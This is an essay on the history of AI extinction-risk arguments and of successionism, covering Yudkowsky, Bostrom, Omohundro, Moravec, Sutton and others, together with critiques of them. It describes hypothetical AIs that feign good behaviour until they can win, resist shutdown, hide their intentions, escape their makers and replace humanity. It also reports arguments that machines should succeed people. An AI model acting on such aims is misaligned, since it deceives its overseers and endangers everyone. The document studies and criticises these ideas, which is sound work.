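In December 1996 Yudkowsky had put his approach to AIs in one line on the Extropians' list: "program 'em right, give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose." Two years later another member asked for the reasoning behind his pursuit of the Singularity, and Yudkowsky (1998) set it out on 3 December. In outline, it runs as follows:

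1. Start with no goals at all.
2. Either at least one goal has real value, or none does. If none does, every choice is as good as every other, so this possibility never favours one action over another. It is therefore safe to act as if something has value, even without knowing what.
3. A superintelligence is the best means of finding out what has value, and it would try to act on what it found.
4. So creating a superintelligence is worthwhile, whatever the ultimate goal turns out to be.

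Yudkowsky assumed that moral questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion, and that nobody yet knew them. The following month, he wrote that if he did know the answers, he would not be building superintelligences "to clue me in".

Simple arithmetic shows why the second step looks convincing. Let *p* be the probability that something has objective value, and let *V* stand for how good an action is in that case. The expected advantage of action A over action B is

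*p* × [*V*(A) − *V*(B)] + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The value of *p* affects the size of the advantage but cannot turn it into a disadvantage. Someone who thinks life is almost certainly meaningless should therefore choose the same action as someone who is sure it has meaning.

This works only if there are no other possibilities, and Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, pointed to one. Things may matter to particular people without mattering objectively. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, the result might be good by the AI's standards and bad by his, with no higher standard to settle the matter. Let *q* be the probability of this case, and let *U* stand for how good an action is by people's own standards. The advantage of A over B is now

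*p* × [*V*(A) − *V*(B)] + *q* × [*U*(A) − *U*(B)],

and the new term does not disappear. Suppose that hurrying to build a superintelligence is 10 points better than waiting if objective values exist, because the machine will follow them. If only people's own values exist, hurrying is 100 points worse, because the machine has no reason to spare anyone. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, the total is 8 − 20 = −12. These numbers are invented, but they show that even someone who is 80 per cent confident in objective morality may have good reason to wait.

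Yudkowsky replied the same day, saying that Fabulich was criticising an outdated version. In the current version, the AI assumed only that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This reply preserved the AI's ability to choose but removed the reason for trusting its choices, since the option most correct to the AI might be fatal to Fabulich.

Bostrom identified a separate weakness in the third step. In February 1999 he was working on the Transhumanist FAQ, whose draft proposed building tolerance and respect for human well-being into the core of an AI's programming. According to Bostrom's reply, Yudkowsky wanted him to add that some people thought this would be a "hideous mistake". Another participant suggested making sure the machines thoroughly understood human morality. Bostrom answered: "Understanding is not enough; the will must also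 be there."

He explained the difference with RatioBot, an imaginary program in a small two-dimensional world. RatioBot has a list that gives every possible state of that world a score, and a module that simulates every sequence of actions ten moves ahead. It then carries out the sequence that leads to the highest score it can reach. A cleverer version has an extra module that looks further ahead and sets subgoals. This makes it better at reaching high-scoring states but doesn't change the scores, which Bostrom called the program's fundamental values.

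Yudkowsky objected that people do revise their deepest drives. He wrote that he was trying to abolish his own survival instinct because evolution had produced it for reasons unrelated to what was right. But he was judging that instinct by an aim he already had, to do right, and RatioBot has no such aim. Bostrom asked another member of the list, who expected a superintelligence to improve its goals, "Improve according to what standard?"

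Yudkowsky was confident partly because he expected a faulty AI to stop. In December 1998 a member of the list asked what would prevent an AI from deciding that life was pointless and turning itself off. "Absolutely nothing," Yudkowsky (1998) replied, and he thought this made the design "fail-safe". The later extinction argument concerns an AI that very competently keeps pursuing a goal nobody wanted.

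Bostrom had argued that people already know some moral truths, for example that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He thought it would be right to delay the Singularity by a year if that would greatly improve everyone's chances of surviving it. Yudkowsky replied that delay gave humanity more time to destroy itself, and that people should leave such obligations to the superintelligences. He briefly saw the danger that morality might not bind the superintelligences, which he said would be a "REAL problem", but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

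Bostrom also did not yet hold the whole modern argument, because he thought designers could easily avoid unintended consequences by making a superintelligence want to interpret its values as its creators had meant them. Billy Brown, who had sided with Yudkowsky over the FAQ, was more worried about such consequences. He imagined an AI that starts from a rule against harming humans, extends it to animals, decides that killing cows is murder and blows up a McDonald's. Brown argued that stating a set of moral principles does not determine what a machine will decide to do.

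In April 1999, Yudkowsky announced a separate mailing list for people trying to reach the Singularity as fast as possible (*LIST: Singularitarians*, 1999). Its charter excluded ethics and the question of whether a future was desirable in principle, and referred such discussions to the Extropians' older list, so this debate had to continue there.

### Friendly AI as a contingency plan

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he first doubted his belief in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. By his own reasoning, nothing would then be right, including sparing them. But people with this preference would have a reason to oppose his project and support a different one. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the new Singularity Institute and presumably had this preference. Yudkowsky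 therefore began to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine, a problem he came to call "Friendly AI".

The archive shows that Fabulich had sent Yudkowsky nearly the same objection in March 1999, with the spare parts as an example, and that Yudkowsky had declined to go over the matter again. The 2008 essay does not mention this exchange. He may have forgotten it, or the objection may have persuaded him only once it concerned someone he felt indebted to.

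Yudkowsky recalled that in 2001 he treated Friendly AI as insurance against an unlikely failure of his main theory, and the early documents support this. In the April 2001 edition of his principles, he wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and he still called this "probably true". But he no longer knew whether being super-ethical would involve anything people would recognise as kindness or love.

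*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) was his book-length attempt at the fallback. As in 1999, he disliked the idea of restraining a machine with rules it would want to escape. He proposed instead that the AI treat its goals as an uncertain description of what its programmers had been trying to convey. A correction from them would count as evidence about the true goal, so a machine pursuing that goal would have a reason to accept it. He also described how a harmless goal could turn deadly. In his example, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, converts the solar system into computers to work on the answer, killing everyone.

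Yudkowsky's politics changed much less. The study's table of contents has a minus sign beside "relinquishment", the idea of giving up dangerous technologies, and a plus sign beside "selective support". In a 2003 exchange on two mailing lists, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had ignored the role of politics in making AI safe, and quoted his low expectations of any rules Congress might adopt.

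In 2008 Yudkowsky thought he should have stopped in 2001 and reconsidered everything. He credited himself with dropping at least one idea, a huge open-source project to build the AI. Dropping it made his plans more secretive, but at the time he had justified the change on grounds of efficiency rather than safety. In a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he explained that he had come to think a private team might manage with fewer resources.

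### The reversal of late 2002

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the old belief collapsed in late 2002, when he saw what his early proposals would have done. He had begun to think of intelligence as optimisation, a process that steers the world towards outcomes that rank highly by some measure. Nothing in the process makes the measure a good one, as Bostrom had tried to show him with RatioBot. Yudkowsky also concluded that a plan could be the best one available and still kill everybody. He decided that he did not know how to build a safe AI and should stop saying he was ready to start.

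The only source for this date is his recollection. A commenter on the essay quoted a message from Yudkowsky dated 9 December 2002, which said he would like to see research organisations pursue human intelligence enhancement, but the commenter could not tell whether it came before or after the reversal. By May 2003 Yudkowsky was describing in detail how a well-meant AI might kill everyone. The other documents therefore place the change between April 2001 and May 2003, which is consistent with his account but does not confirm it.

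In his next major proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he suggested that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act on that. The AI would still answer the moral question, as in his old plan, but it would look for the answer in people's wishes rather than in the structure of the universe. He also warned that the word "superintelligence" was misleading, and thought "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" was more accurate.

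Another commenter on the 2008 essay, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought the new caution was itself risky. He argued that someone who tries to make AI friendly without a concrete design will probably miss important things, and will also take so long that a less careful group gets there first. Someone replied that arriving first is worthless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Both points are reasonable, and they leave a careful group with a dilemma, because hurrying to beat a careless group may make it careless too.

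### The smiling mannequins

Hibbard had proposed training machines to value human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would teach them to recognise it in faces, voices and body language. In the message that Hibbard answered on 30 May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine too. The example can be followed step by step:

1. During training, the machine's score rises whenever it sees signs of happiness. Only happy people produce these signs, so "make people happy" and "make things that look like happy people" earn the same score.
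2. The machine happens to acquire the aim of making things that look happy. While it is weak, helping people is the best way to pursue this aim, and everyone thinks the training has worked.
3. It becomes intelligent enough to realise that its makers would correct it if they knew. It goes on helping people until it calculates that it would win a fight.
4. It then replaces people with mannequins, which are smaller and smile all the time.

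Three general claims support this story. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave them their best-known forms between 2008 and 2012.

**The orthogonality thesis** explains why the machine does not give up its goal as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at finding means to ends, could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The machine can understand that its makers wanted real happiness and still prefer mannequins. Bostrom thought this might hold even if objective moral facts exist, because a machine could know them without being motivated by them. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it refutes the belief that intelligence guarantees goodness but does not show that a machine with a bad goal is likely.

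The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the wider argument for extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence of the human kind to be dangerous, and this includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrower skill at achieving fixed goals. A machine that can reflect on its goals might reconsider them, and one that can't might be too limited to take over the world.

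Bostrom's old question about standards offers an answer. A machine can think about its goal without having a reason to abandon it. If it judges its goal of making mannequins by how many mannequins will result, it has no reason to change. Strategy, engineering and persuasion also seem to require reasoning about the world much more than moral reflection. Müller and Cannon show that the thesis depends on how one defines intelligence, but their objection also assumes that reflection tends to lead minds towards the same good values. Yudkowsky believed this in 1998, but nobody has established it.

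**Instrumental convergence** explains why the machine hides its aim and turns on people. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Without special precautions, it would resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also try to get more computers and protect its goal from alteration. Omohundro wrote that such tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's 2012 list was similar: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. All of these would be useful to a mannequin-maker, which would also have reason to turn on people because they threaten its plans and are made of matter it could use.

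Mathematical work supports parts of this. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in many simple environments where an agent can be shut down, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow was more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that rationality pushes agents with randomly chosen desires towards preserving those desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices for later, but found no general push towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that the case for catastrophe was weak at best.

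A defender can reply that a machine would resist correction just to keep its goals and options. That is a serious problem, but much less serious than killing everyone. A machine with a modest or short-term goal might find a war with humanity far too risky. The argument for extinction also requires a machine with goals that reward almost unlimited resources and enough power to take them safely. Hanson had disputed that a machine would gain such power in the 2008 debate about a local takeoff, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

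**The fragility of value** explains why getting the aim nearly right may not help. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts and that losing even one could ruin the future. In one of his examples, a machine that understood every human value except boredom, the desire for variety, might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. In the mannequin story, the missing part is that somebody must feel the happiness.

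This claim has attracted the most varied objections. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from rewards, with one simple kind of neural network. Yudkowsky replied that the problem affects learning from examples and rewards in general, and that a critic can always appeal to some other algorithm that "in some unspecified way" avoids it. Hibbard denied that Yudkowsky had shown any general problem. Yudkowsky was right that a finite set of examples always fits more than one aim, but this does not show how far the learned aim will be from the intended one. Further training could also easily rule out mannequins.

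Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued in a 2014 paper that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would see that such a plan was an absurd misreading of its instructions. Rob Bensinger, a writer who worked for Yudkowsky's institute, had answered an earlier version of this objection in a 2013 post, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He argued that the machine would see that its makers had meant something else, but would act on what training had actually instilled. Designers might get around this by giving the machine a desire to follow its makers' intentions, as Bostrom suggested in 1999. Instilling that one desire might be easier than listing every human value, but designers would still have to get it right through training.

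Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, attacked the argument more directly in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argued that small errors in an AI's values may be tolerable, since people's values also differ and not every powerful person causes a catastrophe. Machine learning can also capture very complicated things, as when programs that generate pictures of faces include noses although nobody wrote down what a face requires. Defenders answer that producing a typical face is much easier than searching every possible object for the one that scores highest as a face, because an extreme search finds the errors in any measure. The damage from a small error therefore depends on how hard the machine optimises. Language models have since sharpened the dispute because they plainly understand a great deal about what people value, but Bostrom never thought a superintelligence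 would lack that understanding.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect everyone to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods or knowledge at all like today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, without specifying its aims, and nobody can read its aims from the result. For this reason, they describe AIs as "grown" and not "crafted". Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who love sweet food and who went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners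 and contraception. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for would be unlikely to have predicted either invention.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a well-chosen target would not reliably become the machine's own aim. This goes further than the mannequin story, where the experts made the recognisable mistake of rewarding the signs of happiness instead of happiness. As in earlier arguments, a machine with strange aims would have reason to take energy and materials that people need, and to prevent them from building a rival, even if it hated no one. Apart from its ending, the book's fictional scenario closely resembles what Yudkowsky had hoped for in 1999. An AI called Sable hides its intentions, escapes from its makers and gathers resources before anyone can stop it.

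The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a 2025 review that evolution is a poor guide to training. Evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can choose the training data, test the result, look inside the system and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares think these advantages are too weak, because developers still shape mostly what they can observe, and a capable system may behave differently once it has more options. The evolutionary comparison shows that selection can produce unexpected aims, but it is a single case with no designer, so it cannot show that careful training will almost always do so.

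MacAskill also thought the book moved too quickly from imperfect aims to fatal ones. An AI that cared even slightly about people might leave them a small share of a vast future, since it would give up little by doing so. In the book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI would have to care in the right way. An AI that somewhat liked human company might breed more convenient companions, much as people bred wolves into dogs. This is possible, but the reply again depends on the fragility of value, so it will not persuade anyone who already rejected that claim.

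Their final argument is that people get only one try. Engineers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to defeat them, but they need to know how it will act once it is strong enough. If they are wrong, nobody survives to correct the mistake. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in her review that this argument depends on a sudden jump in ability, and that the book does little to defend that assumption. She argued that if progress is gradual, each system closely resembles the one before, and people can learn from failures that are not yet fatal. Max Harms, a researcher at the institute, replied that the argument doesn't require a sudden jump, because even with gradual progress there must be a first time that AI could win.

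Harms is right about the logic, but gradual progress would still change the odds, because people would reach that moment with years of evidence from slightly weaker systems. That evidence would be worth much less if those systems, like the mannequin-maker, behaved well only because they knew they could not yet win. Someone confident that everyone would die must therefore believe both that strange aims are nearly unavoidable and that tests on weaker systems would fail to reveal them.

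## Machines as humanity's successors

Someone could accept every prediction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and still see no reason to prevent human extinction. Premise 4 of the extinction argument is that the end of humanity would be a loss rather than a rightful succession by better beings. Successionism is the opposing view, that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. It has much the same origins as the extinction argument. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who did most to popularise successionism, raised questions that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson then took up on the early mailing lists.

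### Moravec's mind children

Moravec first set out his view as a doctoral student at Stanford. Moravec (1978) wrote in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* that even well-meaning intelligent machines would "threaten our existence" by competing with people for the same place in nature. Robots no cleverer than a person would cost less to make and maintain, would never tire, and could work in space without the huge life-support apparatus that people need. They would win by ordinary competition, so Moravec reached something like premise 3 without needing premise 2.

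He then asked why any sane person would hurry towards this, and gave two reasons. If the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would soon lose to the Soviet military or to its trading partners. If the whole species stopped, it would almost certainly die out eventually, from a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster that only a large and growing civilisation could survive. As a consolation, he wrote that the machines, humanity's "intellectual, but not genetic, progeny", would inherit the universe and take along everything people consider important, including the information in their minds and genes. They could bring human beings back if they had a reason to. Since people already die and live on only through their children and their culture, he thought they should be glad for that culture to become as robust as possible.

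Ten years later, in *Mind children*, Moravec (1988) turned this into a general account of evolution. Humans inherit both genes and culture, and culture has so far needed human bodies to carry it. In passages quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he argued that machines carry more of it every year. Once they can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can evolve without people, and human DNA will be "out of a job". He described the result as a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

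Moravec explained how this might happen to the science-fiction writer Charles Platt, in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*:

1. By about 2040 robots do every job better than people. Robot-run companies pay taxes that support everyone from birth, a plan Moravec described to another interviewer, Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, as retiring "the entire human race".
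2. The companies move some of their factories and research into space, where energy is plentiful and there are no regulations.
3. One company goes bankrupt and leaves its space division unsupervised. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".
4. These machines compete, evolve and outgrow the ones on Earth, and eventually want the planet for themselves. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected a "swift and painless" takeover.
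5. The machines are curious about their origins, so they recreate human civilisation in a simulation.

When Platt called this humanity's demise, Moravec disagreed. He said the robots would continue humanity and would not make it extinct, just as children do not make their parents' generation extinct.

The last step is the weakest. Moravec thought the machines would keep many human priorities because they would have developed from human programming. But by then they would have competed unsupervised for a long time, which would favour whatever helped them compete. Curiosity about their origins also wouldn't guarantee goodwill towards humans, since biologists are curious about laboratory animals but still harm them in experiments.

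Moravec has since lost part of his reason for expecting a gentle handover. In July 2026 *New York* magazine published his first interview in years. According to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he compared people and robots to parents and children when he believed that programmers would decide every detail of a robot's motives. Neural networks don't allow this, because they develop their own structure from data. He now thinks that people will have to make way for the machines in any case, and that the networks' ability to get around restrictions already shows that control will not work well. His view of neural networks is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view of how companies "grow" AI, but he draws the opposite conclusion.

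Moravec also recalled a debate with Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had compared *Mind Children* to *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum accused him of talking about the genocide of biological humanity. According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), Moravec replied that no species lasts forever. This doesn't answer the charge, because murder is wrong even though no person lasts forever either.

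### Merger, war and a shared fate

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) treats Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as sources of a single dream in which technology frees the mind from the body. The two differed over who would succeed humanity. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. Tiny devices would connect their brains to computers, and the artificial part of each person's thinking would grow until it far exceeded the biological part. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described the resulting world as "still human", although it would go beyond humanity's biological roots. If he is right, people will not have to decide whether to welcome a successor, because the successors will be people who have merged with machines.

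This depends on whether the person survives the change. In a 1991 interview revisited in TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050*, Kurzweil imagined scanning someone's entire brain and building a computer with exactly the same wiring. The copy would remember being that person, but the original might still be alive, and would probably not agree to die just because the copy existed. Moravec's 1978 essay had suggested a method that never produces two rival versions of the patient. A robot surgeon replaces about a hundred brain cells at a time with a program that imitates them, while the patient stays awake and presses a button to compare the program with the cells. But the end result is the same as copying the whole brain and destroying the original, so anyone who thinks that only the gradual method preserves the person has to explain why the speed of the replacement matters.

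Merging with machines might also just delay humanity's replacement. Moravec thought that enhanced people would keep exchanging their memories and skills for better ones, until "the very concept of you" became fuzzy. Anyone who refused would have to compete with minds that had given up whatever slowed them down.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who tried to evolve artificial brains in Japan in the 1990s, expected a war over whether to build godlike machines, rather than a gentle handover or a merger. He called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and thought people could never be sure how artilects would treat them, because the machines would be too complex to understand and might change themselves unpredictably. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that "Cosmists" would see building them as humanity's destiny, while "Terrans" would see it as an unacceptable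 risk and would have to attack before the machines became too strong to stop. He thought the war would kill billions. De Garis was torn but leaned towards the Cosmists. Unlike Moravec, he recognised that many people would fight rather than accept succession, so people might die in a conflict over premise 4 before any machine killed anyone.

The "Globalism" principle in Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* admitted believers in humanity's extermination, as long as they expected to die too. He meant it to exclude anyone who wanted a private Singularity, such as a person hoping to be the first to move into a computer and leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky compared this with libertarianism, which means wanting liberty for everyone and not just for oneself. He worried that without the rule, people would call singularitarians Nazis and be right.

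He went further under another principle, "Solidarity", where he imagined people somehow learning that every possible superintelligence would kill them all. He thought humanity might still unite behind this "Shiva-Singularity", because a death that helped bring about something better seemed to him less pointless than death from old age or war. He much preferred a future in which everyone lived and grew without limit, but he did not consider extermination a decisive objection.

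Sharing the risk shows that the believer is not selfish, but it does nothing for everyone else who would die. A pilot who deliberately crashes an airliner shares the passengers' fate, and nobody thinks this gives the pilot the right to choose it for them.

### Descent by ideas

Successionists often argue that AIs would be humanity's children because they would inherit human ideas, though not human genes. Gregory Paul and Earl Cox make a strong version of this argument in their book *Beyond Humanity*, which Charles Rubin quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis. Paul and Cox wrote that a better organism will crowd people out, but that this will end only humanity's "physical existence as a biological life form".

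Hanson gave the argument a more careful form in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He imagined people on Earth worrying about future descendants who will live in space. Once both groups exist, each might have reason to take its own side. But before anyone lives in space, the future people of Earth and space are equally descendants of everyone now alive, and nobody has a general evolutionary reason to favour either group. Hanson thought the same was true of humans and AIs, except that AIs would spread through the range of possible minds rather than through physical space.

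Hanson allowed one exception, saying that hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. For AI, this exception seems to cover nearly everyone, since people's biological descendants will not be AIs and may have to compete with them. His argument also covers only hostility that comes from evolution. People can prefer a future for other reasons, for example because it contains friendship and does not begin with their deaths.

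The comparison with children has a more basic flaw. Parents die of old age, not because their children replace them, and their children have children of their own. In Moravec's story, the new generation causes the death of the old one and prevents every later human generation. People who talk of "mind children" appeal to the affection that parents feel for their real ones, but whether an AI deserves it depends on what the AI is like and how it behaves. Owing its existence to human ideas is not enough, since that would also be true of a machine whose only goal was to make smiling mannequins.

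### The moral worth of artificial minds

Another argument starts from the claim that a mind's moral importance depends on what it can experience, not on whether it is made of cells or silicon. This idea has a long history outside transhumanism. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) notes that a "Humanity League" protests against the treatment of robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, and that the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964. Harris found later contributions from animal ethics, environmental ethics and law, as well as transhumanism.

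Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, uses the idea to support succession. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a University of Toronto event that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that AIs held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as people's "successors".

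If machines can suffer, people should not mistreat them, but it does not follow that machines should replace people. To reach that conclusion, a successionist must also assume that the world should contain as much good experience as possible, and that machines could have more of it than people. The same reasoning would justify killing today's humans to make room for happier ones, which few people would accept. Even someone who did accept it would need to show that humans and machines could not coexist, which is hard to do when the universe has so much unused space.

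The machines might also have no experiences at all. In 1970 Good gave a world of unconscious machines a value of zero, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom described a technologically magnificent society with nobody in it to benefit as a "Disneyland without children". Moravec, however, told Blair that a robot that keeps a model of its own behaviour would describe itself in terms such as "I was loving" or "I was afraid", which he thought came very close to human consciousness. He asked Platt how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it claimed to be and seemed to be.

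The philosopher Michael Scriven had proposed a similar test in 1960, which Harris describes, in which people teach a robot English, teach it not to lie, and ask whether it is a person. The test is much less useful for today's language models, because they learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe their feelings. A model could describe feelings convincingly whether or not it had any, and its makers can train it to answer yes or no. A denial is also unreliable, so nobody can rule out that machines are conscious. But replacing humanity would be permanent, so a mistake about whether the machines were conscious could never be corrected.

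Consciousness alone would not make machines worthy successors. The machine Yudkowsky imagines, which repeats a single best experience forever, might enjoy it very much, but most people would still think a universe full of such machines had lost nearly everything worthwhile. Successors would need to have good lives by some standard that people have reason to accept, and the fragility of value is an argument that this would not happen by accident.

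Platt asked Moravec about the rights of people who did not want this future. "They'll get used to it," Moravec replied, adding that the free market would let everyone choose. People would buy a cleaning robot, then one that learned, then one that claimed to be conscious, and they would like each one. But someone who buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to the later steps in Moravec's scenario, in which machines in space evolve beyond anyone's control and take the Earth from everyone, including people who never bought a robot.

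### Evolution and inevitability

Moravec told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". If AI is certain to replace people, opposing it may seem pointless. Some successionists add that the universe has always been heading toward this replacement.

Moravec's 1978 reasons for pressing on are both questionable. His point about competition is a good reason for one country not to stop alone, but it is equally a reason for countries to agree to stop together. His point about natural disasters gives nobody a reason to hurry. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had had a 1 per cent chance of wiping out the species in each century, its chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The real risk is therefore probably much lower. This evidence is imperfect, because nobody would be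 here to calculate the odds if humanity had died out, but it suggests that people have a long time to decide what to build. They could also protect themselves from asteroids and viruses without creating their own replacements.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his *Principles*. He thought that somebody was bound to create either a superweapon or a superintelligence within a thousand years, so people could choose only which came first. Delay would also condemn many people to die of old age. He wrote that 150,000 people died every day, or about 55 million a year, which was 0.9 per cent of the roughly six billion people then alive. If a friendly superintelligence would end death immediately, and only people already living are counted, then a year's delay can be expected to save more lives than it loses when it lowers the chance of extermination by more than about 0.9 percentage points. The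 deaths are a serious loss, but they justify hurrying only if waiting makes almost no difference to safety.

Sutton has made the fullest recent case for inevitability. He gave it in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or shared point of view unites humanity, so people cannot agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
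3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that either AIs or people enhanced by AI would take over. The first step of his argument overstates the problem, since countries without a common government have still agreed to ban biological weapons, although some have violated the ban. The fourth step depends on what the intelligent beings want. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could want people to remain in charge. Because Sutton's conclusion includes enhanced people, his argument does not show that machines must replace humanity.

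Sutton also thinks people should welcome the change. In *The future of AI*, a talk on 10 February 2026, Sutton (2026) called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and said people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In the interview, he described a sequence in which dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life now produces beings it has designed.

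Here the argument moves from what is to what ought to be, but describing how the universe develops does not establish whether the next stage will be better. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and people have no obligation to be proud of that stage of the universe's development. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This condition is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the claim that the change is inevitable, because an inevitable change will also happen to people who refuse it.

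Sutton's politics have a related problem. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that in a speech in Edmonton he opposed central control and favoured "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. This kind of cooperation works best when each side has something the other needs, but Moravec argued that people would eventually have nothing to offer.

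Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", appeals to physics instead of evolution. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist using the pseudonym Beff Jezos, started this online movement with others in 2022. Its founders held that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy, that intelligent civilisations do this especially well, and that people should help the process along. They declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence and life. But releasing energy quickly doesn't make something good, as a forest fire shows. Support for the movement is also a poor measure of support for succession, because many people who use the label simply want faster technological progress and less regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent sympathiser, presented AI in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* as something that would make people more capable.

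### Support for succession in the AI industry

The best-known dispute over succession was between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was present, described it in *Life 3.0* (2017). At a party in California, Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. Musk asked how he could be sure that such minds would not destroy everything people cared about. Page accused him of being "speciesist" for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. Accounts of the date vary between 2013 and 2015, and most of what is publicly known about Page's side comes from other people.

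The accusation uses a term that in animal ethics means ignoring a creature's suffering because of its species. Musk's question was different, because even a person who cared equally about every mind could object to one group of minds killing another.

The podcaster Daniel Faggella takes such objections more seriously. He asks researchers on his programme *The Trajectory* what should come after humanity and how people should define a "worthy successor". Sutton was the guest on one episode, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Faggella defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. He thinks it would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and values, and that a careless race between companies could easily produce something without these qualities. He therefore agrees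 with Yudkowsky that most ways of losing the world to AI would be a disaster, and does not share Page's confidence that things would turn out well.

It is unclear how many AI researchers hold such views. Large recent surveys have asked researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but the answers do not show whether they would mind a successor they considered better. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote in 2023 that he had met many experts who privately favoured humanity's replacement. This is one person's impression, and someone who works on extinction risk may notice such people more than others would. Sutton's prominence is not good evidence that his view is common, since two other Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have publicly warned about extinction.

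### Whether the hoped-for future would also end the species

The philosopher Émile Torres has accused Yudkowsky and Soares themselves of wanting humanity replaced. Torres, who groups transhumanism with six related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, made the accusation in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a response in Truthdig to the pair's 2025 book.

Torres points out that Yudkowsky and Soares do not oppose superintelligence forever. Their institute wrote in a 2024 report that it would be "tragic" never to build smarter-than-human systems, and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. Torres distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which the human species dies out whether or not it leaves posthuman descendants, from *final extinction*, in which it dies out and leaves none. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares count posthumans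 as part of "humanity" and care only about avoiding final extinction. Torres argues that the species would disappear whether or not superintelligence could be controlled, because an uncontrollable one would kill it and a controllable one would create posthumans who made it obsolete.

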